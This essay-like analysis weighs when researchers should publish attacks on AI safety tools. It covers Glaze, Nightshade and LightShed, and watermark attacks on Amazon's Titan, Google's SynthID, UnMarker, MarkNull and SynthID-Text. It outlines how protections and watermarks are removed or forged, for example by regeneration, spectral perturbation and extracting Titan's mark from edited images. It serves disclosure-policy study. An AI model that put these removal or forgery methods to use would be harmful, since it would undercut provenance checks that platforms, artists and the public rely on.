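Even if criminals eventually rediscover every flaw, most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. Discounting future harm by 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that discovery by a criminal would have to cause 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher for disclosure to break even. He thought that unlikely, because large-scale attacks get noticed. He cited an estimate that secret flaws leak after about a month on average.

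Rescorla admitted that his data were in bad shape, and later work weakened part of his case. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found evidence that the supply of vulnerabilities was being depleted in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. A larger 2006 study by Ozment and Stuart Schechter showed that the decline began later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated, but that researchers were still finding fewer flaws in the old code over time.

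More importantly for safety tools, Rescorla limited his argument to routine flaws of a known type and thought research into new types might well be worthwhile. An attack on a watermark often reveals a new type of flaw, because it exposes a weakness in a whole way of marking images rather than a bug in one program. Attackers also seem more likely to rediscover such a weakness, since any of them would think of cropping, resizing or regenerating a picture, whereas a programming error in an operating system can go unnoticed for a decade. A game-theoretic study, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, is consistent with this, because in its model disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws takes the attacker little effort.

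Rescorla took the company's behaviour as given, but Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how a body such as CERT/CC could change it by choosing the length of the embargo. A company bears only part of the harm that its flaw causes, so it typically releases a patch later than would be best for society. A shorter embargo makes it release the patch sooner, and in their model a longer embargo doesn't always produce a better patch. Where some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature, the case for a short embargo is stronger, although users who can't do so may end up worse off.

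This is the best theoretical argument for fixed deadlines, and it also applies to an operator that is slow to introduce a better watermark it has available. It is weaker where hurrying would not produce a fix.

### Why AI research may favour attackers

AI researchers faced the same question in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

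Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that these critics had borrowed conclusions without checking whether the conditions behind them still held. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or couldn't use it. It most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks" level of ability. Working code widens this group. Rescorla cites a study of ordinary software in which Browne and colleagues found that break-ins were fairly rare while only a description of a flaw was available and rose dramatically once attackers had a tool.

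How much publishing helps defenders depends largely on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. Software flaws can usually be patched, and patches are easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness that Matt Blaze published in 2003, which let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out its master key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but Blaze came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

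Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often more like a flaw in a physical lock than a software flaw that can be patched, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Detecting AI output is only a partial answer, since attackers can train their systems against the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does with software flaws.

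Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with research that gives people a new capability, such as generating convincing text. An attack on a safety tool is closer to an ordinary software flaw in one respect, because an operator built the tool and its users need to know if it fails. But the points about repair still apply in full. So does their warning about the common excuse that publishing does no harm because somebody else would soon have published the same result. They reject this because everyone in the field could say it. The test should be whether attackers would have found the method themselves.

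### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a researcher finds an attack on a watermark, and that if every potential attacker knew the method, they would do 100 units of harm a month. Publishing raises the share who know it from the 20% who would find it on their own to 80%. The operator needs three months to produce a fix, and the calculation covers 24 months.

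If she says nothing and the operator never fixes the flaw, harm runs at 20 a month and totals 480 over 24 months. If she publishes at once, harm runs at 80 a month for the three months before the fix. The fix then cuts it by 95%, to 4 a month for the remaining 21 months, and the total is 324. If she tells the operator privately and publishes when the fix is ready, harm stays at 20 a month for the first three months before dropping to 4, and the total is 144. This lower total is the usual argument for coordinated disclosure.

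Now suppose that the fix leaves 90% of the harm, perhaps because most marked pictures are already in circulation.

| Choice | Months 1–3 | Months 4–24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, no fix | 60 | 420 | 480 |
| Publish at once; fix leaves 5% | 240 | 84 | 324 |
| Wait for the fix, then publish; it leaves 5% | 60 | 84 | 144 |
| Publish at once; fix leaves 90% | 240 | 1,512 | 1,752 |
| Wait for the fix, then publish; it leaves 90% | 60 | 1,512 | 1,572 |
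| Publish at once; fix leaves 90%; people stop relying on the tool | 240 | 151 | 391 |
| Wait, then publish; fix leaves 90%; people stop relying on the tool three months later | 60 | 346 | 406 |

With the weak fix, publishing at once leads to a total harm of 1,752, more than three times the total under secrecy. An embargo barely helps, because nearly all the harm comes after it ends. Publication does less harm than secrecy only if people respond by relying on the tool less, so that a successful attack does less damage. If the harm from a successful attack falls from 100 to 10 after the third month, immediate publication leads to a total of about 391.

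The last row is the least intuitive. If people need three months to change their habits after hearing the news, waiting three months to tell them is slightly worse than telling them at once. An embargo allows time for a repair, and here there is hardly any repair to wait for.

The results are sensitive to the starting guesses. Publication quadruples the share of informed attackers, from 20% to 80%, so waiting and then publishing beats secrecy only if the fix removes at least three quarters of the harm. Rescorla's doubt is in effect that 20% is too high. If only 2% would find the flaw unaided, the harm is 48 under secrecy and 90 under the best publication strategy. The break-even point is 4%. If 70% would find it anyway, the harm under secrecy is 1,680, nearly as much as from publishing at once with the weak fix, so any drop in reliance makes publication the better choice.

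The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Partial publication.** The 80% depends on what the researcher releases. If withholding the code kept it at 40%, publishing at once with the weak fix would cost 876 instead of 1,752, though that is still more than secrecy.
- **Silent repair.** An operator that fixed the flaw well and never described it would bring the total down to 81, lower than any row in the table. But without a deadline it may not bother, which is the point Arora and colleagues make.
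- **Lessons for other tools.** A published attack may stop a different company, or a legislature, from adopting the same weak design. None of that benefit appears in the totals.
- **Growth over time.** Harm per month stays constant in the example, whereas in reality people keep adding files that the flaw exposes.
- **The cost of giving up the tool.** People who stop relying on a watermark lose whatever good it was doing them, including in the many cases where nobody attacks it.
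- **Who is harmed.** A single total treats a newspaper that misjudges a photograph and a person falsely accused of faking one as interchangeable.

A researcher also can't look up any of these figures in advance. She can usually estimate how well a fix would work and sometimes judge how obvious her method is, but she mostly has to guess how much people will change their behaviour.

### Flaws that no one can repair

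In *Why I attack* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, who has co-written many attacks on machine-learning systems, argues that the more patchable a flaw is, the longer a researcher should let the operator work on it before publishing. If the operator can do nothing with a warning, he sees little reason to delay. His extreme example of an unpatchable flaw is a break in AES, a standard encryption method. Switching to another method wouldn't protect encrypted files that others had already saved, and each day of delay would add to the number of those files.

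He describes how he has applied this. His group found that it could corrupt the training data of AI models for under $100 by buying expired web domains that data collections still linked to. It warned the maintainers, who added checks before the paper came out. When he and his colleagues worked out how to copy part of a commercial language model through its public interface, OpenAI changed the interface before they published. Another group independently published the same idea a week later, which suggests that the share of people who can find such attacks unaided can be high. OpenAI had 90 days before publication to deal with an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. But he publishes attacks on new schemes for encrypting private datasets as soon as he can, because nobody can take back a dataset once it is public.

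One of his cases, probably the most instructive, doesn't fit the simple rule. As a first-year student at the University of California, Berkeley, Carlini found that he could change other students' enrolment if they visited a web page he controlled. The bugs were simple, but the system was so old that nobody who understood it still worked there. He said nothing for four years. Publishing would have given pranksters an easy attack, the students couldn't choose a different enrolment system, and no other university was likely to copy this one. So publishing a flaw that is hard to repair helps if it lets somebody avoid the harm, by leaving the tool or never adopting it, but the difficulty of repair is not by itself a reason to publish quickly.

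The fall from 100 to 10 in the worked example can't happen with an enrolment system, because its users can't leave. A legally required watermark is an intermediate case. The companies that must apply it have limited freedom to stop, but the people who read its results can decide how much weight to give them.

### Glaze and the attack on it

Glaze tries to make a picture useless to anyone who wants to train an AI model to imitate the artist. Unlike the tools that regulators rely on, it doesn't label the picture for a detector to read. But it is used in a similar way. An artist adds a nearly invisible alteration to a picture, releases the picture, and can't change the copies that other people save.

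Glaze's developers, a University of Chicago group that includes the computer scientist Ben Zhao, were responding to real harm to artists. Anyone can train an existing image generator further on a modest number of an artist's pictures and get a model that produces new work in that artist's style. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that people were sharing such models for free, that professionals were losing their livelihoods to them, and that art students were leaving the field.

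Glaze first picks a style quite unlike the artist's own. It then makes small changes to the picture so that the part of an AI model that detects style registers the other style, while a person sees almost no difference. A model trained on a set of such pictures learns the wrong style, so its imitations of the artist come out wrong. In the developers' surveys of artists, 92% found the alterations small enough not to spoil the value of the art, and 93% judged that the protection worked. The developers also tried some countermeasures of their own and reported that Glaze withstood most of them.

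In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They treated protected pictures by ten artists with simple, widely available methods, including image upscaling, and trained image generators on the results. They also trained generators on the same artists' unprotected pictures. Then they showed people pairs of imitations, one from each kind of generator, and asked which was the better match. If the treatment had removed the protection completely, people would have chosen the imitation based on protected art about half the time. For the most effective method, the median was above 40% against each of the three tools.

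The team concluded that all the existing protections were easy to bypass and gave artists a "false sense of security". It recommended developing non-technological protections instead. The ease of the attack matters as much as its success. It needs no special skill or secret knowledge of Glaze, and some of the methods use software older than the protections, so a determined imitator might well have found one without reading about it.

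The researchers sent the Glaze team a draft before publication, mainly so that it could check for errors, and did not wait for a fix. They first posted the paper on 17 June 2024. In its public reply, the Glaze team thanked them for testing the tool rigorously and disclosing the attack responsibly. The team had used the notice to write its own version of the attack, and confirmed that the method significantly damaged the protection in version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. On the day of the reply, it announced version 2.1, with short-term changes to resist this kind of attack, and promised a stronger update later.

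The team also reported that the attack removes some of the artist's detail along with the protection, because it replaces many of a picture's pixels with an AI model's predictions. In the team's tests, the damage was worst on faces, textured work and high-contrast images. Pictures with flat colours and smooth surfaces were more vulnerable to the attack, as were styles that image generators already know well, such as anime and cartoons.

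However, according to an update to the reply, the researchers shared their code with the Chicago group, and it produced better images than the group's own version of the attack had. The first tests had therefore somewhat understated how well the attack worked. An operator that has only a written description may misjudge how bad a flaw is, which is a good reason to give it a working proof of concept even when the public doesn't get one.

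Zhao criticised Carlini in front of 15,000 members of a public Discord server, and Carlini responded with "Why I attack" a week after the paper appeared. He wrote that he attacks systems mostly because he enjoys puzzles, but also that nobody can fix a defence without knowing that it is broken. He holds that publishing an attack on Glaze early is "strictly better" because an imitator can download an artist's protected pictures today, wait for someone to break the protection, and train on them then. A new version of Glaze can't protect those copies, and with every day of delay, more artists post pictures they wrongly think are safe.

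### Whether a false sense of security is worse than none

The Glaze team took the paper's message to be that imperfect protection is worse than none, and disagreed. Virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters all fail sometimes, and people are still better off with them. Artists face imitation every day, so a tool that works for a year or two helps them even if somebody later breaks it. The team also says most artists understand this is a continuing contest and are prepared to update their software and treat their pictures again.

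Hönig and colleagues make a narrower claim in their summary, that such tools can't reliably protect artists. But the stronger claim follows if artists take more risks because they trust the tool. An illustrator who lives on commissions has to show her work online to get any. Glaze may take some of her time and slightly reduce image quality, but it hinders at least the careless imitators, and she would have posted the pictures anyway. Another artist might otherwise have kept her best work offline or posted only small copies, but she posts full-size versions because she believes Glaze makes them safe. When the protection fails, she is worse off than if Glaze had never existed.

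The dispute is partly about how many artists resemble the first and how many the second, and neither side has offered figures. The Glaze team knows its users better than its critics do, so its claim that artists understand the risks deserves some weight. But in the original survey 93% of artists judged the protection successful, and a user who read that could reasonably expect more than the tool later delivered. The firewall comparison is only partly right. An update that fixes a hole in a firewall protects the computer from then on. Artists who treat their pictures again are protected against people who haven't yet copied them, but not against anyone who saved the earlier versions.

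Carlini's "strictly better" is too strong, however, because it leaves out the artists who have already posted their work. Suppose an illustrator has 200 protected pictures online and adds five a month (these numbers are also invented). A three-month embargo would leave her with 15 more exposed pictures, an increase of under 8%. Immediate publication would let imitators attack the first 200 three months sooner. If she lost commissions in those months, that would be a real harm, even if the imitators would have managed it eventually. Early publication helps artists who are still deciding whether to trust Glaze, but it can harm those who already rely on it.

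Most of his conclusion still holds because the attack was so easy. If many imitators could already do it with ordinary software, then publishing it enabled few new ones, and it was mainly the artists who didn't know about the flaw. This is the case in the worked example where 70% find the flaw unaided. Publishing within a short time was therefore probably right for Glaze. The decision would have been closer if the attack had needed real expertise, or if artists had had no way to stop using the tool.

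Artists also had limited options for acting on the warning. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that telling people to decide for themselves isn't empowering when they have no good options. An artist can post smaller images, post fewer of them or support legal action, but for someone who needs the internet to find clients, none of these is a full substitute. Hönig and colleagues urged others to develop better remedies but had none to offer.

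### LightShed

A year later another group attacked Nightshade, a companion tool from the same Chicago laboratory. Glaze protects an individual artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to discourage AI companies from training on pictures without permission. It alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them misidentifies what they show, and might, for example, confuse one kind of object with another. By the time of the attack, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

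*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns from publicly available examples what the protections look like, then finds and removes them. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, did the work during an internship at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Her Cambridge department reports that LightShed recognised pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and restored them to a usable form.

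The two parts of that result, recognising Nightshade and removing it, affect artists differently. A company that recognises a Nightshade picture and leaves it out of its training data has done what the artist wanted. The artist is harmed when the company strips the protection and trains on the picture anyway. But recognition also makes Nightshade less effective at deterring companies from collecting everyone else's pictures, because a company that can filter out the altered ones no longer has to fear them.

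The researchers published the paper openly at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, and they and their universities sought publicity for it. They did not put the code online, but readers can request it from Foerster by email, according to the researchers' page, LightShed. The page also quotes her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi on working with other scientists and artists to build tools that can resist stronger attackers. In remarks reprinted in Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten*, the researchers called LightShed "primarily" an effort to raise awareness and said they had followed strict responsible disclosure protocols.

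Withholding LightShed's code was more useful than withholding the code for the 2024 attack would have been. Hönig and colleagues relied mostly on software that anyone can get, so keeping back their scripts would have protected few people. LightShed requires building and training a dedicated system, which a hobbyist who copies artists' styles is unlikely to manage from a paper. Such hobbyists fall into Shevlane and Dafoe's group of people who can use a result but not produce it. Nightshade was designed mainly to deter large AI companies, whose engineers could rebuild LightShed from the published description, so the email requirement would delay them briefly at most.

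## Attacks on watermarks and how they were disclosed

Glaze and Nightshade have to hide their changes from people while keeping them strong enough to mislead an AI model. Similarly, an image watermark has to be unnoticeable to people but still detectable after somebody crops, compresses or screenshots the picture. Google DeepMind designed SynthID, its family of watermarks for AI-made images, video, audio and text, to survive all three, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026).

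Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and one hobbyist published attacks on SynthID, Amazon's watermark and more than a dozen academic designs. Only the attack on Amazon's watermark clearly went through coordinated disclosure.

### Why a mark that survives editing can be removed

A watermark detector has to look for the same features in every picture. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner asked which features could work. Individual pixel values can't, because they differ so much between pictures that forcing them into a common pattern would cause visible damage. A mark confined to one part of the picture disappears when somebody crops or blurs that part. The remaining option is the overall mix of gradual and abrupt changes in brightness across the picture. This mix is similar in all realistic pictures, so an operator can shift it slightly, in the same way every time, without anyone noticing.

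A watermark has to survive ordinary editing, which limits where it can be hidden. A fragile mark could sit almost anywhere in a picture, but a screenshot would remove it. An attacker can take advantage of this limit. Slightly disturbing the mix of detail throughout the picture will probably damage the watermark, even if the attacker doesn't know which company's it is or how it works.

This argument is weaker for a newer kind of watermark. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it in steps into a picture, and some watermarks are hidden in that starting noise. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *MARKNULL* that UnMarker, Kassis and Hengartner's attack, mostly leaves such marks readable. Their own attack weakens the mark by weakening the measurable statistical relationship between the finished picture and its starting noise.

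Regeneration is a more general method, in which the attacker redraws the picture with an image generator that adds no watermark. A faint watermark often doesn't survive this. *Watermarks in the Sand*, a theoretical paper which Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) summarise in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, shows that even a strong watermark can eventually be removed by an attacker who can keep making small random changes and check each time that the picture still looks good. Goonatilake and Ateniese still see a use for watermarks, because they can catch people with less skill or patience.

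None of these removal attacks requires knowing the operator's method or key, so keeping the design secret gives little protection against removal. Putting a particular company's mark on a genuine photograph does require learning something about that mark. Secrecy therefore gives more protection against forgery, and publishing what the mark looks like is more harmful.

### Old files keep the old mark

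A new watermark protects only pictures made after it is introduced, and the operator still needs the old detector to read earlier ones. Changing how the detector reads the existing mark can also help with pictures already in circulation, if enough of the signal survives in them. A researcher deciding how long to wait before publishing an attack needs to know which of these repairs is possible.

In spring 2026 Google announced that people had used its tools to make more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). By October more than 180 billion items carried SynthID, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The two figures may not count quite the same things, but the total appears to have grown by roughly 15 billion items a month.

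If Google needed a three-month embargo to replace the watermark, then at that rate about 45 billion more items would carry the old one by the end, a 25% increase. Publishing the attack immediately would expose the first 180 billion three months sooner. This is the illustrator's problem with Glaze on a far larger scale, and it has no good solution if the attack forges the watermark. Google could treat the old watermark as doubtful on any file that first appears after the switch, but people often repost old pictures, and few files carry a reliable date.

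### Amazon's Titan watermark, 2024

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a way to forge and remove the watermark on images from Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Titan Image Generator. AWS also offered a checking tool, which either found no mark or rated its confidence that one was present as low, medium or high. HiddenLayer needed only the generator and the checking tool.

The flaw was in Titan's editing function. When a customer uploaded a photograph and asked Titan to change one small part of it, Titan added its mark to the whole picture. The customer could then find the mark by comparing the edited picture with the original. With the mark, HiddenLayer could label a genuine photograph as Titan's without visibly changing it, and the checking tool detected the mark with high confidence. HiddenLayer could also remove the mark from a picture Titan had generated, and the tool no longer detected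 it.

HiddenLayer demonstrated the attacks on a few example pictures and gave no success rate. Moving a watermark from one picture to another worked only when the target had few sharp edges or edges similar to the source's. This limit offered little protection, because someone who wants to discredit a particular photograph can start from that photograph. The small sample also matters less for forgery than for removal, because one convincing forgery of the right picture can cause harm.

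HiddenLayer reported the flaw privately through AWS's disclosure programme. On 13 September 2024 AWS changed Titan so that it marks only the parts of a picture it has altered, and customers didn't have to do anything. HiddenLayer then published a full account with code for both attacks, and AWS thanked HiddenLayer for how it handled the matter.

This was probably about as well as coordinated disclosure of a watermark flaw can go. AWS ran the generator, the mark and the checking tool, so it could make the change centrally, as VeriSign had done with RapidSSL. Two gaps probably remained. AWS described a change to how Titan adds the mark, not to how the tool reads it, so an attacker who had already saved a suitable pair of pictures made from a photograph might still have been able to forge the mark on that photograph. HiddenLayer also found that the tool could usually recognise the mark in a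 fragment of only 32 by 32 pixels. A genuine photograph with one trivial AI edit might therefore still test positive, and people who rely on the result need to know that it may refer to only one corner of the picture.

### UnMarker, 2025

Kassis and Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, presented the UnMarker attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. They assumed an attacker who has the marked picture and can rent a powerful computer for a short time, but knows nothing about the watermark and can't consult the detector. They tested UnMarker, combined with mild cropping, on seven academic schemes. Against the sturdiest type, which alters the structure of a picture, it cut the detection rate to 43% at best. They concluded that the attack made the schemes useless and that watermarking is not a viable defence against deepfakes.

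That conclusion seems too strong for a detection rate of 43%. A platform still benefits from catching two in five of the pictures whose watermarks people have tried to remove. Such a rate deters attackers more when they can't consult a detector, because someone who has treated a single picture can't tell whether the mark is gone and may not risk using the picture. But Google lets people check files for SynthID in Gemini, its AI assistant, and in Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. On 7 October 2026 it also opened a website where anyone can upload a file, as Novak (2026) reported in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*.

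The University of Waterloo publicised the work in *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. The piece reported that the method worked more than half the time on different AI models, including those using SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, but did not give the number of test pictures for either. It named OpenAI, Meta and Google as companies that rely on watermarks, but did not mention any private notice to them. The researchers made their code public.

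Kassis defended publication by arguing that malicious people could work out the same method. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's test, that is the right question to consider, but he offered no evidence that attackers would find the method themselves. UnMarker relies on an original analysis of where watermarks can be hidden and on custom optimisation methods, which few people who want to remove a watermark could have produced. Most of the academic schemes had no operator to warn. SynthID and Stable Signature did, and the researchers could have given those operators the code some weeks early with little downside. A long embargo would have been harder to justify, because if Kassis and Hengartner are right about where watermarks can be hidden, neither company could have fixed its scheme quickly.

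### The April 2026 SynthID release

In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny published a written account and code that he said could strip Google's SynthID watermark from pictures or insert it into others. Weatherbed (2026) reported in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that he used signal processing on 200 pictures he had made with Gemini, without a neural network or inside access. Weatherbed's article mentions no private report to Google, so this appears to be a case of full disclosure.

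Aloshdenny's detailed claims were more modest. He couldn't erase the mark; at best, he could interfere with decoding until it failed. He praised SynthID's engineering and thought it was meant to make misuse troublesome enough to deter most people. Google's spokesperson, Myriam Khan, told Weatherbed that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". Weatherbed hadn't run the code, but judged that it didn't let an unskilled person remove or add the mark at will.

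These statements are compatible. Google denied that the tool works systematically, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes works, and Aloshdenny said much the same. Neither side gave a detection rate over a reasonable number of pictures, though either could have measured one.

If the attack only stops the decoder from reading the watermark, the result looks the same as if the watermark were missing. The difference matters to Google because, if most of the signal is still in the picture, a better detector might recover it, even from pictures already put through the attack. The claim about inserting the watermark is more worrying, but Weatherbed's article contains no evidence that it worked. A private report would have given Google time to test both claims. Instead, Google had to answer questions about code that was already public, and outsiders learned little from its denial about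 how often the attack succeeds.

### MarkNull, August 2026

Cao and colleagues, most of whom work at Queen's University in Canada, tested their attack, MarkNull, on nine academic watermarks, with 100 pictures for each. Like UnMarker, MarkNull needs no detector and no knowledge of the watermark, though it uses a publicly available image generator. The standard version takes 5 to 10 seconds per picture. A faster version takes half a second on a data-centre graphics processor and needs only about 6 gigabytes of its memory.

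Eight of the nine watermarks carry a string of bits. The detector tries to read the string and reports a mark if the share of correct bits passes a threshold. Pure chance would get 50% right. Before any attack, the detectors read 99.8% of the bits correctly on average, and after MarkNull they read 53.1%. The individual results are more mixed:

| Watermark | Share needed for detection | After UnMarker | After MarkNull | After the faster version |
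|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT-SVD | 69% | 100% | 55% | 66% |
| RivaGAN | 75% | 88% | 60% | 71% |
| HiDDeN | 69% | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| Stable Signature | 69% | 93% | 49% | 47% |
| VINE | 62% | 99% | 65% | 56% |
| SleeperMark | 69% | 100% | 43% | 39% |
| Gaussian Shading | 65% | 99% | 42% | 70% |
| PRC | 60% | 91% | 51% | 48% |

After MarkNull, VINE's detector still read 65% of the bits correctly on average, above the 62% threshold for detection, so a typical VINE picture would still test positive. The faster version had the same problem with Gaussian Shading. The overall average of 53.1% looks close to chance partly because results in the low forties on two schemes offset results around 60% on others. Results far below 50% aren't a clean removal either, because the operator can flip all the bits and recover the message. Cao and colleagues make this point about some rival attacks on video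 watermarks.

UnMarker did badly in this comparison. It got below the threshold for only one of the eight schemes and left 93% of Stable Signature's bits readable, although the Waterloo announcement had listed Stable Signature among UnMarker's successes. It also took more than 700 seconds per picture. The two attacks performed similarly on the ninth watermark, Tree-Ring, whose detector reports only whether a mark is present. Detection fell to 46% after UnMarker and 43% after MarkNull.

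Some of the gap may come from how Cao and colleagues ran UnMarker. They say they used the original paper's settings, but Kassis and Hengartner also relied on cropping, and the inventors of a new attack have little incentive to get the best out of an old one. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that UnMarker is universal. A regulator who read only the 2025 announcement would have thought that every watermark could already be removed, but this evidence suggests that many could not be, at least with UnMarker.

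Cao and colleagues combined five automatic measures of image quality into a score out of five. MarkNull averaged 3.9 and UnMarker 3.0. The scores depend on which attacks are compared, because each measure is scaled from the worst attack to the best. The researchers also showed examples side by side, but they reported no ratings from independent viewers like those Hönig and colleagues collected for Glaze.

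### The test on SynthID

The most important result for regulators and platforms comes from a small test. Cao and colleagues made 20 pictures with Imagen 3, a Google image generator, and attacked their SynthID marks. MarkNull and its faster version both removed the marks from all 20 pictures, as did UnMarker and five of the other six attacks they tried. The sixth, a weak form of regeneration, failed on every picture.

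Twenty successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate in the high eighties. At a rate of 86%, a run of 20 would still happen about one time in 20, so the test rules out only rates much below that. Google also uses SynthID on several generators, but all 20 pictures came from one.

The researchers couldn't use SynthID's detector directly, so they asked Gemini, which runs the detector and describes the result in words. That description can be wrong even when the detector is right. When Novak had Gemini make a picture of two politicians on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot and then asked about it, Gemini replied that the mascot had been added to a real photograph, although no such photograph existed. A verbal answer also can't show whether the mark is gone or just below the detection threshold. But the weak attack served as an accidental control. Gemini still recognised SynthID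 in all 20 pictures after that attack, so it wasn't simply missing marks that were there.

The test will also be hard to repeat, because Google can change the detector at any time. Google updated it in October 2026 after the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that it had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Repeating the August test today might give a different result for reasons unrelated to the attack.

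Earlier work had tested removal attacks on commercial watermarks for AI images, although Cao and colleagues call their study the first to do so. HiddenLayer removed Titan's mark in 2024, and the University of Waterloo reported tests on SynthID. In 2000, the SDMI contest showed how a commercial music watermark stood up to such attacks.

More surprisingly, one of the attacks that removed the watermark from all 20 pictures was a form of regeneration that other researchers had published in 2024. It scored 3.66 for quality, against 3.87 for MarkNull and 3.70 for the faster version, and it also takes about a second or less per picture. So people who wanted to strip SynthID had a workable method two years before MarkNull appeared, and MarkNull probably gave them little new. Ars Technica's headline a month earlier, which called SynthID hard to break, also makes sense. The mark is built to withstand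 ordinary editing, which is all most people will do to a picture, but someone who can run research software on a good graphics card appears able to remove it.

The disclosure was poorly organised. The researchers write that they "will disclose" their findings to Google's security team, but also that their code, trained model and test samples are already public. Unless they told Google earlier and forgot to update the sentence, attackers could download the tool before Google had heard about it. The researchers also write that they avoided giving instructions that would make it easier to attack systems in use, yet the public package includes a detailed step-by-step guide.

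Of everything released, the trained model most lowers the skill an attacker needs. Without it, an attacker would have to assemble a training set and train a model on a powerful machine. The finding that Google's mark fails against several known attacks could have been useful to regulators even if the model had not been released. Cao and colleagues argue that releasing everything lets others reproduce their work. That is true of the nine academic schemes but less true of SynthID, because nobody outside Google can reproduce its detector.

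### Watermarks in text

Text has far fewer places to hide a watermark than images do. Goedecke (2026) explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a picture is full of visual noise that people can't see, whereas a reader notices almost any change to a sentence. A text watermark therefore has to work through the model's choice among acceptable words, and rewording the passage weakens it.

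In the 200-token passage from the first section, the mark raised the count of favoured tokens from an expected 100 to 140. If the detector reports a mark at 128 or more, which is four standard deviations above chance, someone would have to replace about 30% of the tokens to get below the threshold, because each replaced token goes back to an even chance of being favoured. They would need to replace fewer if the favoured half depends on the preceding word, because each replacement then also disturbs the next token. Rewording by hand is tedious, but another AI model can do it quickly, and the text, unlike a picture, needn't lose any quality.

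SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, picks each word through a knockout tournament. Candidate words compete in several rounds, called layers, and values computed from a secret key decide which ones advance. The detector uses the key to score the words in a passage and, in its simplest version, averages the scores. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang proved that this average becomes vulnerable as the number of layers grows. They used the weakness to design an attack that they say breaks the system completely without any knowledge of its inner workings. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and released their code.

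Since the proof concerns the average, Google may be able to respond by scoring text differently. Because this would change the detector, it could also cover text that people have already copied and saved. Few of the image attacks can be fixed this way, so the case for giving the operator some notice is stronger here.

The tools that ordinary users find are often much cruder. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put an invisible watermark in text from its model Claude. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that within days people were offering programs to remove it, and that one project had collected more than 4,500 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of these programs only strip metadata or hidden characters, and one developer admitted that the part meant to handle word choice didn't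 work yet.

Nobody could check the claims because Anthropic hadn't released a detector. Withholding it kept attackers from testing their tools, but it also kept researchers from showing users that the tools were useless. SC Media pointed out that users were also putting themselves at risk by installing software from strangers with no way to verify it.

### The traces that removal leaves

A person who strips the watermark from a fake photograph usually wants the image to pass as an ordinary photograph. Goonatilake and Ateniese, of George Mason University, argued in May 2026 that most research on removal had overlooked this. Researchers counted an attack as successful if the detector found no mark and the picture still looked good, without checking whether the removal had left traces.

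The two researchers tested six attacks, including UnMarker and several kinds of regeneration. For each attack, they trained a classifier to tell attacked pictures from unattacked ones, drawing on about 158,000 photographs, artworks and AI-made images. They applied common edits such as cropping and compression to both groups and standardised the file formats, so that the classifiers couldn't rely on incidental differences. When set to wrongly flag about 1% of unattacked pictures, the classifiers caught at least 99% of attacked ones. A single classifier trained on all six attacks caught 97.6%.

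In a separate test, they examined 750 outputs, 150 from each of five attacks. Only one had lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the trace classifier. Because a picture could fail on any of these three counts, including by looking too different, this result is weaker evidence about traces than the 99% figure.

Attackers can adapt to some extent. When the researchers adjusted one attack's output to fool the classifier, 99.97% of the pictures got past it, but a new classifier trained on those pictures separated them perfectly from ordinary ones. Goonatilake and Ateniese also showed that a removal method could in theory leave no trace, under idealised conditions that no current tool meets. Cao and colleagues tried a simpler trace test on MarkNull. It caught more than 90% of attacked pictures for one watermark, but the results overlapped more with those for untouched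 pictures when they used the faster version.

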